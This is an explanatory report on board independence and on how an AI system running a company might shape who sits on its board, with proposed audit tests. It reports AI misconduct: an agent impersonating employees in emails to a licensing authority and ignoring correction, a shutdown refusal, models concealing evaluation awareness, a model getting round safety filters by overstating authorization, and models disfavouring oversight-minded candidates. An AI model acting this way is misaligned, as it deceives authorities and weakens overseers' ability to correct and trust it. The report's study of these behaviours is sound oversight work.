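Some companies are moving to states whose laws favor management. Texas, for example, lets companies require a minimum shareholding before an investor can submit a proposal or sue on the company's behalf. Between January 2025 and May 2026, 33 Delaware companies proposed moving to Texas or Nevada. The move was certain to pass at the 12 with a controlling shareholder, and it passed at seven others where insiders held large stakes. It passed at only six of the remaining 14. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports that nearly all proposals to change states passed in 2026, but its count includes controlled companies and moves from states other than Delaware, such as Exxon's from New Jersey.

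Proxy advisers are losing influence too. *Who Are the Real Winners Under UPC?*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, quotes an activism consultant who said that challengers effectively need the support of at least one of the two main advisers to win a seat. Federal agencies and several states have put both firms under legal pressure, and one of them, Glass Lewis, plans to stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations in 2027. The three largest index fund managers have each split their voting between two teams, although the teams still often vote alike. Challengers may have to persuade more investors one by one, which favors whoever has more money to spend. But companies can also be less confident of the index funds' support than before.

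AI is taking over some of the proxy advisers' work. JPMorgan's asset managers have replaced outside recommendations with their own AI-driven platform. This could help challengers if the system reads long filings more carefully than a busy analyst. It could also repeat one mistake at hundreds of companies, which was already a common complaint about proxy advisers. Saffari advises companies to consider how AI will interpret what they publish, so some will presumably start writing for it. An assessor can ask a company's largest investors whether a person reviews the system's votes on contested seats. There isn't yet good evidence on whether AI makes investors more or less likely to support the board.

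### How three sisters replaced a board

Even owners with a clear majority can take years to change a board. In *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), a Delaware judge told the story of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with 90 stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Arthur Demoulas, the chief executive, owned 28.4% of its parent company. His three sisters owned 20.4% each, and a family trust held the rest.

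Arthur ran the business very well but saw little need for a board. In 2012 he told directors, "There's only one boss in the company." In 2014 a rival branch of the family won a majority and had him fired. Employees walked out, customers stayed away and the company came close to bankruptcy, until Arthur and his sisters bought out their cousins for $1.6 billion. He returned with a friendly board of five, and at trial he couldn't think of anything he had wanted that those directors had voted against.

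| Date | Change | New outside directors |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Steve Collins, an investor, replaces one of the five | 1 of 5 |
| Early 2021 | The sisters remove a second and elect Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer | 2 of 5 |
| October 2023 | They elect Michael Keyes, a property executive, to a seat vacant since 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| January 2025 | They remove a third ally | 3 of 4 |
| August 2025 | They remove the last one | 3 of 3 |

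The sisters never had to run a proxy contest, since they could elect and remove directors by signing a written consent. They went slowly because they hoped a few independent directors would change how Arthur behaved.

The first two directors achieved little. Arthur refused to give them his cell phone number, said he didn't use email, and came to board meetings without any other executives. His personal lawyer took the minutes. Once the new directors had a majority, they asked for budgets, a say in large investments, meetings with senior managers and a succession plan that didn't depend on his children. He made almost no progress on any of it. In May 2025, after hearing rumors of another walkout, they suspended him and several of his allies, and in September they fired him.

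This is a reason to be cautious about the single seats that activists now tend to win. One or two new directors can ask questions, but a chief executive who controls the information can outlast them. A co-option score would also be misleading for this board, because all three new directors joined after Arthur became chief executive, but his sisters chose them and he opposed at least two.

Arthur argued that the directors were simply working for his sisters, and some evidence supported him. Hachigian was one sister's neighbor, and he and Collins discussed their options with another sister's lawyer. But the judge, Travis Laster, found that the directors had made their own decisions. They resisted one sister's demands to move faster, and they ruled out the whole next generation as successors, including her son, who worked at the company. Arthur had to prove that the directors acted in bad faith,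 and he failed. Laster wrote that only time would tell whether firing him was wise. Arthur's spokesperson still called it a coup, but told Boston 25 News that Arthur wouldn't appeal.

The record also shows that outsiders can infer little from a board's ordinary votes. In April 2024 the directors unanimously gave Arthur a bonus and a raise. Soon afterwards, Hachigian wrote a list of options that included replacing him.

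### Seats reserved for other shareholders

Arthur's sisters could replace directors because they had most of the votes. Smaller investors can elect some directors in Italy, where the law reserves board seats for minority shareholders. Shareholders vote for lists of candidates, and the reserved seats go to a list with no ties to the winning one. An investor generally needs between 0.5% and 4.5% of the shares to propose a list, depending on the company's size.

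This works even where one person controls the company, a situation in which no American proxy contest can succeed if all shares vote together. One director out of nine can't block anything alone, but can object, demand information and tell other shareholders about a problem.

A few American companies have something similar. Ingles Markets, another grocery chain, has a controlling shareholder, but holders of its ordinary shares elect a quarter of the directors separately. There, an activist won the only contested seat of the 2026 season.

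### The case against making it easier

Making directors easier to replace has drawbacks even when challengers lose. A contest takes up directors' time and several million dollars of the company's money. The threat of one also gives an activist bargaining power. Heath and colleagues cite a model by John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas in which the right to make proposals lets a minority of activists extract concessions that leave shareholders as a whole worse off. Settlements make this more plausible, because a fund with a small stake can win seats without persuading a majority of shareholders.

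Secure directors may also be better at supporting projects that take years to pay off. Research on staggered boards is divided. *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen, 2005) found that companies with them were worth less. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe, 2017) followed companies over time and found no such harm overall, and some benefit at companies that did a lot of research. The later study's method better separates the effect of a staggered board from the effect of the kind of company that has one.

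Proxy contests seem to help shareholders on average. Gow and colleagues cite early research in which share prices rose around a contest whether or not the challenger won. They also cite a later study of 270 contests, where most of the gain came from companies that were then acquired. Some of the benefit may therefore come from selling the company rather than from better oversight.

An assessor can more readily accept a staggered board at a young research company than at a mature one with poor results. Protection from shareholders is more worrying if the chief executive also influences who joins the board, because neither the nominating process nor an election is likely to correct a bad choice.

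## How an AI-run organization could affect who sits on its board

In an AI-run organization, AI systems make most of the decisions that executives normally make. A few small ones exist, but no AI system is publicly known to have influenced who sits on its organization's board. Delaware law requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system can't be a director there. It could still do much of the work that gives chief executives influence over boards, such as suggesting candidates and deciding what directors read.

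### AI-run businesses so far

The best-known examples come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the company went from one vending machine to shops and cafés in about a year. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By September 2026 it had $60,000 left, according to a reporter's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

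Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, seems to overstate the case when he says these AI-run businesses have no human decision-makers. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna, the AI manager, came to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess the employee. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

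Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April with an AI agent called Mona in charge, and it has also struggled. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI costs at least as much as the café brings in.

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco startup, has had better results. In July 2026 it planned to buy one small online business and leave people only the legal duties, such as signing documents and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*. By November it had bought three and put its AI system, Steve, in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that one business's monthly revenue had risen 127.7%, another's was 3% below its level at purchase,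 and the third was too new to judge. These are Skyfall's own figures, and nobody knows how the businesses would have done under human managers.

A human owner still sets Steve's goals and permissions. According to Skyfall AI, software checks each decision against a set of rules before Steve acts, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. The owner sets some of the rules, and others are learned over time. A board overseeing such a system would need to know who can change the rules, because directors may never hear about a decision that doesn't need approval.

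At both companies, the business that set up the AI system also owns what the system runs and can switch it off, so the system has no separate board to persuade.

AI systems may also not yet run companies well enough to stay in charge for long. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 AI models run a simulated software startup for 500 days, three times each, starting with $1 million and no customers. Thirteen models went bankrupt at least once, but only four did so every time. Three ended their best run with more money than they started with, and Claude Fable 5 had the most, at $12.6 million. None did as well as a simple set of fixed rules, which made $15.8 million. The comparison slightly favors the rules, because the researchers picked the best of many versions tested in the simulator. Stronger models have come out since.

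An AI system that loses money would have little of the bargaining power held by the successful chief executive Hermalin and Weisbach describe. But it could still influence who joins the board by comparing candidates and summarizing reports. These are short tasks, which AI models do much better than long ones, so an AI system could start to have this influence well before it could run the company without help.

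### The ordinary routes of influence

Suppose Paul Stritch retires from Northfield Pumps and the board gives most of his work to an AI system. The directors are still people, and they can still replace the system. The system could influence them in much the same ways Stritch did, though some would work differently.

The AI system could consider thousands of people as board candidates, where Stritch or a search firm might think of a few dozen. That could bring in good candidates whom nobody on the board has met. But the nominating committee would see only the names at the top of the list, so it would depend heavily on how the system ranked them. Shareholders might not learn that the system had recommended a director, because the SEC's categories for who recommended a director don't mention software. A company would have to report the system as some other source, if it reported it at all.

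Directors already get most of their information from management. An AI system could answer their questions at any hour and in more detail than a busy executive would, but they would be relying on the system for the facts they need to judge it. Petersson expects that a future chief operating officer won't have many colleagues. At a company like that, directors couldn't easily check the system's account with a finance chief or a factory manager.

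Whoever sets the board's agendas affects how much time it spends on each subject. At Tesla, directors never discussed some of the most important questions about Musk's pay, even though the questions were in their board papers. If the system drafts Northfield's agendas, the chair should at least decide when the board discusses the system's performance, whether to replace it, and the choice of new directors.

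**Advice to individual directors.** A director might ask the AI system whether a colleague should be renominated, or whether an objection is worth raising. Stritch could have had a few such conversations before a meeting, but an AI system could have them with every director. It might also have a complete record of each director's questions and votes, which would make it easier to give relevant advice and to talk a director out of an objection.

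An AI system running a company could draft the proxy statement and answer shareholders' questions about the nominees. Some investors already use AI to decide how to vote, so in some cases the system would be writing for another AI system.

An AI system might have less power than Stritch in one respect. Altman got his job back at OpenAI largely because nearly all of its employees threatened to quit. An AI system with few employees under it would have few people to make such a threat for it. But the directors might still find the system hard to replace if nobody else knew how to run the business.

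### Deliberate influence and by-products

There is little evidence about whether AI systems would deliberately act to get a friendlier board. The closest case involves a licensing authority instead of a board. Mona, the Stockholm café's AI agent, emailed the city's alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a person. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that after someone told Mona to stop, it sent another email under another employee's name. Mona was trying to get a license, not to weaken the department's oversight, but it misled an authority and disregarded a correction.

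Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. Lichtenberg reports that this gave Petersson pause. The refusal is weak evidence that Vendo wanted to stay in charge. Journalists had been trying to trick it all along, including with a forged letter, and refusing to shut down for someone without the authority to order it may simply be good security.

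An AI system could influence who sits on a board without aiming to. Suppose a company rewards its system for getting proposals approved quickly. Proposals pass faster when directors ask fewer questions, so the system may learn to rate agreeable people more highly. When the nominating committee later asks it to rank candidates, it would give such people slightly better scores.

A slight preference can have a large effect on a shortlist. For example, the system might score 200 candidates, half of them agreeable, and shortlist the 10 with the highest scores. If scores typically vary by about 10 points and the system adds three points to each agreeable candidate's score, about 65% of the shortlist will be agreeable, on average. If the committee then fills all nine seats by picking at random from such lists, the chance of an agreeable majority is about 83%, compared with 50% without the preference.

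Both kinds of influence can be undue if they leave shareholders worse off, but they need different remedies. If the influence is a by-product of what Northfield rewards, the company could probably reduce it by changing those rewards, for example by giving credit when directors find a real problem in a proposal. If a system is deliberately seeking a friendlier board, a new reward might not be enough, and the directors would have good reason to keep the system out of the selection process altogether.

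### A human chief executive with a private AI adviser

AI could also affect boards at ordinary companies, where a human chief executive uses it for advice. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, built a model of this. Ferreira was also one of the two economists behind the theory of friendly boards, and the new model has a similar conflict between advising and monitoring:

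1. Shareholders choose how independent the board is, which here means the chance that it will replace a chief executive it knows to be weak.
2. The chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to assess it. Half of all chief executives get it right, and each privately learns whether they did.
3. One who got it wrong can ask the board for help or can secretly ask an AI system, whose advice is worse.
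4. Asking the board reveals the mistake. A chief executive who got the first deal wrong has a one-in-three chance of getting the next one right, compared with one in two for a new hire, so an independent board will find a replacement.

The chief executive will therefore ask the board only if its better advice is worth the risk of dismissal:

(*b* − *a*) × *w* ≥ *π* × *B*

Here *b* is the chance that the board gets the deal right, *a* is the chance that the AI system does, *w* is the bonus for a good deal, *π* is the board's independence, and *B* is what keeping the job is worth to the chief executive.

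The table uses the values from Ferreira and Li's illustrations, scaled so that a good deal is worth $100 million. Keeping the job is worth $4.8 million, the board gets 60% of deals right, and the AI system gets 20% right.

| | Bonus | Expected gain from asking the board | Most independent board the chief executive will ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI adviser | $4 million | $2.4 million | 50% |
| AI adviser, same bonus | $4 million | $1.6 million | 33% |
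| AI adviser, bonus adjusted | $3.3 million | $1.3 million | 28% |

If the board stayed at 50%, a chief executive with an AI adviser would stop telling it about difficult deals. Shareholders want the board's better advice, so they choose a friendlier board. A friendlier board makes the chief executive's job safer, so shareholders can pay a smaller bonus. But a smaller bonus gives the chief executive less to gain from the board's help, so the board has to become friendlier still. The share of chief executives who lose their jobs after the first deal falls from 25% to 14%.

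The chief executive still asks the board and never uses the AI system's solution, but having the option is enough to change the board. With these numbers, the change costs shareholders little, about $0.2 million out of an expected profit of $156 million, but Ferreira and Li chose the values to illustrate the model, not to match real companies.

AI can also make chief executives better at assessing deals themselves. In the model this makes the company more valuable, although the board still becomes less independent.

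Directors can use AI too, but this only partly solves the problem. If AI also raised the board's success rate by 20 percentage points, to 80%, the chief executive with the smaller bonus would confide in a board with an independence of up to 42%, which is better than 28% but still below the original 50%. Using AI to uncover the chief executive's mistakes doesn't help in the model, because by then shareholders have already made the board friendly enough for the chief executive to admit them.

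Ferreira and Li don't test the model on company data, but they cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people who could see an AI system's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know", even though they got fewer answers right. Chief executives with AI advice might therefore ask their boards for help less often because they are overconfident, even if they don't fear dismissal. Both the model and managerial power theory allow for friendlier boards, but the model predicts that the chief executive's pay falls, which helps distinguish the two.

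The model assumes a human chief executive and may not apply to an AI-run organization. An AI system doesn't need a bonus, and its owner can usually record what it consults, so its advice need not be private. It would face a similar choice only if it had some reason to avoid replacement, perhaps because of its training. The model also assumes that shareholders choose how independent the board is. At many companies the chief executive influences that choice, which could make the board friendlier than shareholders want.

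### When everyone uses the same model

Northfield's management, search firm and directors might all use the same AI model. This matters partly because models tend to favor their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had AI models judge summaries of news articles. The models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. This preference grew stronger when the researchers trained models to recognize their own writing better.

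Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025) found the same tendency in a setting closer to choosing directors. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, they simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Candidates whose résumés came from the model judging them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who had written their own. Simple changes targeting the model's ability to recognize its own writing cut the bias by more than half.

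Models also favor other models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and others, found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for how good those models were.

Some of this preference may be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested models on questions with known answers and found that when strong models preferred their own answer, they often did so because it was right. But they still tended to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. None of these experiments involved choosing directors, and the models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

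At Northfield, self-preference could affect how both board candidates and management's proposals are evaluated. If the search firm's model wrote a candidate's biography and the nominating committee used the same model to score candidates, that candidate might get a better score. If a director asked the model to review a plan it had written for management, the review might be too generous, and it would offer little independent judgment even though it looked like a second opinion.

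If a director uses the same AI model that runs the organization, the director's judgment and management's look separate but aren't. A reciprocal interlock creates a similar problem, but with a shared model nobody has to trade favors. The stock exchanges' independence tests wouldn't detect this because they cover jobs, payments and relatives, not the software a director uses.

Shared mistakes may matter even more than favoritism. Suppose management, the search firm and the nominating committee each check candidates, and each misses an unsuitable one 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, an unsuitable candidate passes all three only 2.7% of the time. If all three rely on the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the rate rises to 30%.

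Buying models from different companies would probably help, but less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and others compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Northfield's committee could get a more independent check if its members wrote down their own candidates and criteria before seeing any AI system's ranking.

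## How to measure an AI-run organization's influence on its board

An assessor at an AI-run organization can start with the same records as at an ordinary company, such as who proposed each director and who left after objecting. But one board has too few appointments and departures for those records to support firm conclusions. The assessor can also give the AI system hundreds of test cases in a day, such as requests to draw up shortlists of directors, which would be too many to ask of a human executive.

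No one has published an audit of an AI-run organization's board, so any method for auditing one is still a proposal. Researchers have tried some parts of such an audit separately, mostly in simulated hiring.

### Choose a starting date

A co-option score depends on the date the chief executive took office. An AI system has no obvious equivalent date, because developers may update it every few months, sometimes without changing its name.

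The best starting date for counting seats is the handover date, when the organization first gave an AI system most of the chief executive's work. Suppose Northfield Pumps updates its system every three months and replaces one of its nine directors every six months. After three years, six directors will have joined since the handover but at most one since the latest update. A count that restarted with every update would stay near zero however much influence the system had. A new version also usually keeps the old one's instructions, stored records and rewards, so it may favor the same people. The count should restart only if Northfield switches to an unrelated system and doesn't pass them on.

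For tests of the system's behavior, the relevant date is instead that of the latest change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its reasoning settings. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of job applicants who differed only in whether their names suggested that they were Black or White. The only model from 2023 favored the White names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either favored the Black names or showed no clear preference. A result from an older model can therefore be wrong about even the direction of a newer model's bias.

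A company may not know that its model has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes how to detect this with fixed sets of questions about matters such as self-interest and accepting human oversight. He first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much they varied. With 30 questions, each asked in six wordings, he could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in the steadiest case and 6.5 to 11 points in others.

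### Six signs in the board's records

The table is a proposal, although the human baselines come from real companies.

| Sign | Data | Calculation | Human baseline | Innocent explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats filled since the AI took over | Directors' start dates and the handover date | Seats filled since handover ÷ all seats | 47% on average; about 30% after three years | Ordinary retirements | Finding out who proposed each new director |
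| Candidates the AI first proposed | A dated log of every name and its source | Appointees it named first ÷ all appointees | About 20% came from executives, where companies disclosed a source | It searches more widely than people do | Randomizing the committee's use of its list |
| Appointees' past support for tighter oversight | Votes, speeches and articles by everyone considered | Share of appointees with such a record − share of everyone considered | None published; use the company's earlier appointments | Those candidates declined or lacked other skills | A matched-profile test |
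| Departures of objectors | Objections and departure dates | Objectors' departure rate − other directors' rate | 10.7% against 7.1% left early in China | Age, term limits or a company in trouble | Interviews, and a record of who first suggested each departure |
| Information that reaches directors only through the AI | Important facts sampled from the company's own records | Facts with no other route to the board ÷ all facts sampled | None published, though directors have long relied on management | It may tell directors more than executives did | Checking its account against the originals |
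| Models shared with the board's advisers | The model and version that each adviser uses | Advisers using the AI's model ÷ all advisers | No close equivalent; trading board seats is now rare | Few models are good enough | Planting errors and seeing who misses them |

The 47% comes from Coles and colleagues, whose study ended in 2010. They have since extended their data to 2022, so an assessor could calculate a newer figure.

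A high score on the information sign isn't necessarily bad. *AI and Corporate Governance*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that AI could finally give boards what they need for informed and independent oversight. Whether a high score is a problem depends on whether directors can check the information the system gives them. The sample of facts should come from the company's records rather than the board papers, because Ferreira and Li's model suggests that the worst problems may never reach the board.

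Checking for shared models by name isn't enough, because models with different names may make similar judgments. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models score 500 candidates. The models ranked them almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement. A second model may therefore add little as a check on the first. But half of the candidates were chosen because they suited the job better, so the models may have agreed largely because the answer was clear. Planted errors are a better test because the assessor knows which answers are wrong.

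### An audit of a nine-seat board

Suppose an assessor audits Northfield three years after the handover. The company had nine directors at the handover. Three of them objected to giving the AI system more authority, and all three have since left. One of the other six has also left, and the company has filled all four seats.

| Sign | Finding | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Seats filled | 4 of 9 | Ordinary; about three would be typical, and five would deserve a closer look |
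| First proposed by the AI | 3 of the 4 new directors | High next to 20%, but the AI supplied 30 of the 40 names considered, so three is what chance would give |
| Past support for tighter oversight | None of the 4, against 9 of the 40 people considered | Would happen by chance 34% of the time |
| Objectors' departures | 3 of 3 left, against 1 of the other 6 | Needs a test |
| Information | 16 of 20 facts came only through the AI, and all 16 were accurate | Encouraging, but the true error rate could still be as high as 17% |
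| Shared models | 3 of 5 advisers use the AI's model | A reason to get a separate check |

Fisher's exact test is the usual way to judge a split as small as the one in the departures. It asks how often so uneven a split would arise if objecting had nothing to do with leaving. There are 84 ways to pick three objectors from nine directors, and in four of them all three objectors are among the four who left. The *p*-value, the chance of a result at least this uneven, is therefore

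4 ÷ 84 ≈ 0.048,

which is just below the conventional limit of 0.05. An assessor might be tempted to report that the system drives out its critics, but small changes to the facts would make the result much weaker:

- If one objector left only because he had reached retirement age, and the assessor leaves him out, *p* rises to 0.11.
- If a fourth director, who stayed, also counts as an objector because of a skeptical question she once asked, *p* is 0.17.
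- If two objectors and two others had left, the one-sided value would be 0.40.

The assessor also looked at six signs. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26%. A common correction divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.008 here. No pattern of departures on this board could meet that limit, because even if the three objectors had been the only directors to leave, *p* would be 1 ÷ 84, or 0.012.

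A *p*-value above 0.05 wouldn't rule out influence by the system either. If objectors really had an 80% chance of leaving and everyone else had a 20% chance, a test on a board with three objectors among nine directors would produce a *p*-value below 0.05 only about a third of the time.

Pooling many boards would help, but researchers would need about 980 objectors and 980 colleagues to detect a gap as small as the Chinese one in the table. There are far too few AI-run organizations for that. At Northfield, the assessor should record the departures as unexplained, interview the three objectors, and test the system directly.

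### A matched-profile test

In a matched-profile test, the assessor gives the AI system pairs of candidate profiles that are identical except for the candidate's record on oversight, and counts how often each kind makes the shortlist. Because nothing else differs, a consistent gap must come from that record. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them matched résumés.

Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*. They rewrote the self-introductions in 566 real résumés to produce versions that differed only in attitude to AI. One version expressed trust in AI, one was neutral, one didn't mention it, and one expressed skepticism by stressing verification and human oversight in a constructive, professional tone. Seven models then chose between two versions of the same résumé.

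All seven models preferred each of the other versions to the skeptical one. The version that didn't mention AI beat it by 6 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. When Mao and colleagues compared different candidates instead, that gap shrank to between 0.2 and 6 points, because real differences in qualifications mattered much more. Choosing directors is more like this second comparison, so the effect on a board might be small. But candidates who almost make a shortlist are often hard to rank, and a slight preference could decide between them.

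The same study suggests why a board's attitudes might matter. GPT-4o approved 86.5% of proposals with a fatal flaw when it played boards that trusted AI, but only 14.9% when it played skeptical boards. Both kinds of board approved 97.5% of the sound proposals. The difference is partly due to the study's design, since the skeptical boards were instructed to insist on human oversight. The study also used ordinary résumés and older models, and none of the models ran the organization that was hiring.

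A version for Northfield could work like this:

1. Write 390 profiles of plausible directors, with two versions of each. In one, the candidate once persuaded a board to have outsiders review an AI system. In the other, the candidate persuaded a board to have outsiders review its office leases. The length, tone and outcome are the same.
2. Put each version into a separate search with the same nine other candidates, and ask the system to shortlist five of the ten.
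3. Start a new session each time, so that the system has no record of the other version.
4. Compare how often the two versions make the shortlist.

Both versions describe someone who demands outside reviews, so the comparison isolates the effect of AI oversight. A third version that mentions no review would show whether the system avoids directors who demand outside reviews of any kind.

The number of profiles depends on the smallest gap worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting shortlisting rates of 60% and 50%, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, each group needs about

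(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

profiles. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so 390 is a sensible target. A gap half as large would take about 1,570 profiles in each group.

This calculation treats the two groups as unrelated, but matched versions often get the same result, which makes the comparison more precise. If only 20% of the pairs had different results, about 155 pairs would be enough, but the assessor won't know that percentage in advance. Running 39 profiles ten times each is a poor substitute for running 390 profiles once. If results for the same profile had a correlation of 0.3, those 390 searches would be only about as informative as 105 separate profiles.

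The same person or model should write both versions, because Pagan and colleagues found that about two of 25 strong candidates could lose their places depending on which model wrote their cover letters. The writer shouldn't be the system under test. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of bias tests on résumés, warns that the format of an audit's questions can create apparent bias. The assessor should therefore check that any gap also appears when the system ranks the candidates or answers yes or no about each one.

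### What a gap would mean

A gap wouldn't prove that the system was protecting itself. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models tend to favor AI in general. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%. A system with that bias might rate a candidate lower for having questioned an AI system, no matter who ran the company.

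The assessor can separate these explanations by repeating the test with a director search for a similar company that has a human chief executive. If the gap appears only when the new director would oversee the system, self-protection becomes a more plausible explanation. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two gaps would take nearly 800 profiles in each of four groups, which is practical with an AI system.

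Experienced directors should also judge some of the profiles. They too may prefer the candidate who reviewed the leases, perhaps because they think reviewing AI systems wastes time. If so, the system would be no more biased than the people it replaced, though Northfield might still want to correct it.

The same method can test the system's advice about sitting directors. The assessor could ask the system whether to renominate a director, using two versions of the director's file that differ only in whether the director had opposed one of the system's proposals. This is a much better way to investigate the objectors' departures than counting four empty seats, but nobody appears to have tried it.

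Telling the system to ignore candidates' views on AI may increase its bias, so any correction needs to be tested separately. When Mao and colleagues gave GPT-4o an instruction of this kind, its preference for the version that didn't mention AI over the skeptical one rose from 13 points to 82.

### Whether the system behaves differently when tested

AI models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read records of tests and of real conversations and judged which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and newer models generally did better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of six models also differed between tests and real use. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 was often aware of being evaluated and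 didn't always mention it.

The evidence is mixed on whether models answer differently when they recognize a test. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would get a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates toward the side that would trigger the donation. Adding a note that the question was part of an evaluation reduced this bias on average. But Kaplan cites research by Knecht and others in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In his own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests gave similar results to the rest.

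If a system behaves better when tested, a gap found in testing probably exists in real use too. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, because one may still appear in real use.

If a test uses fictional directors, a system with internet access can look them up and find that they don't exist. Cutting off its access would also hint that it is being tested. It would be better to use the files of real people who have agreed to take part and whose careers have attracted little publicity. The assessor would include or leave out a true fact about their record on oversight. The test searches should use the same instructions and document formats as Northfield's real ones and be mixed in with its ordinary work.

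Test results can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan deliberately trained a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers on self-interest were almost as good as those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. This was an extreme case in a small model, but it shows that changing a setting can expose behavior that a test missed. Northfield should test both with the setting it uses and with reasoning off.

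Counting the system's choices is more reliable than relying on its own explanations of them. In Betley and colleagues' study, Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the donation while still adjusting their estimates toward it.

### Randomize how the committee uses the AI's list

A biased shortlist affects the board only if the nominating committee follows it, and the committee may well do so. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they had chosen different groups equally often.

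At Northfield, a coin toss could decide whether the committee sees the system's list before or after it makes its own shortlist. This would give a fair comparison, but a board that fills one or two seats a year would take decades to produce a clear answer.

Randomizing within each search is faster. Suppose the system recommends ten of the 40 people in the file. The committee sees its recommendation for five of them, chosen at random, while the other five stay in the file unmarked. Twenty searches would provide 100 marked and 100 unmarked candidates, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shortlisting rates of 70% and 50%. Several companies could pool their searches, perhaps through one search firm. There is no published example of either method in a board search.

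The results are most useful alongside the matched-profile test. If the system has a clear preference but its recommendations don't influence the committee, Northfield's tool is faulty but its board is not yet captured. If the committee follows nearly every recommendation, even a small preference matters.

### Keep records outside the system's control

Several of the six signs depend on records that the AI system itself might write. AI tools already summarize board papers and help take minutes, according to Stevens & Bolton's *Bot on board?* (2026). If Northfield's system drafts the minutes, it could soften an objection or leave it out, and the count of objectors would be wrong. A person should therefore record each objection, and the director who raised it should confirm the wording.

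Northfield should also keep:

- every candidate's name, with the date and the person or system that first suggested it
- every version of each shortlist, including the names that someone removed
- the system's conversations with directors about candidates or colleagues
- every change to the model, its instructions, its permissions and its reasoning settings.

An outside firm could hold these records in storage that the system can't edit. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes or deletions can be detected. Directors might not speak freely if colleagues could read their conversations, so the firm should keep records of those conversations sealed unless a test result gives it a reason to look.

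Some evidence suggests that access rules alone may not be enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports that monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. At that rate, a system that produced 100,000 responses a month might do this up to ten times a month. None of these cases involved board records, and keeping such records with an outside firm is a precaution that nobody has tested in an AI-run organization.

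### Fix the thresholds first

The nine-seat audit shows how much can depend on who counts as an objector. Before they see any results, the independent directors and the outside firm should settle such definitions and agree on how large a gap matters and what will happen if they find one. Even careful researchers can leave some of this open. Kaplan fixed his main comparisons before each experiment, but not the limits he used to judge whether a result was close enough to zero.

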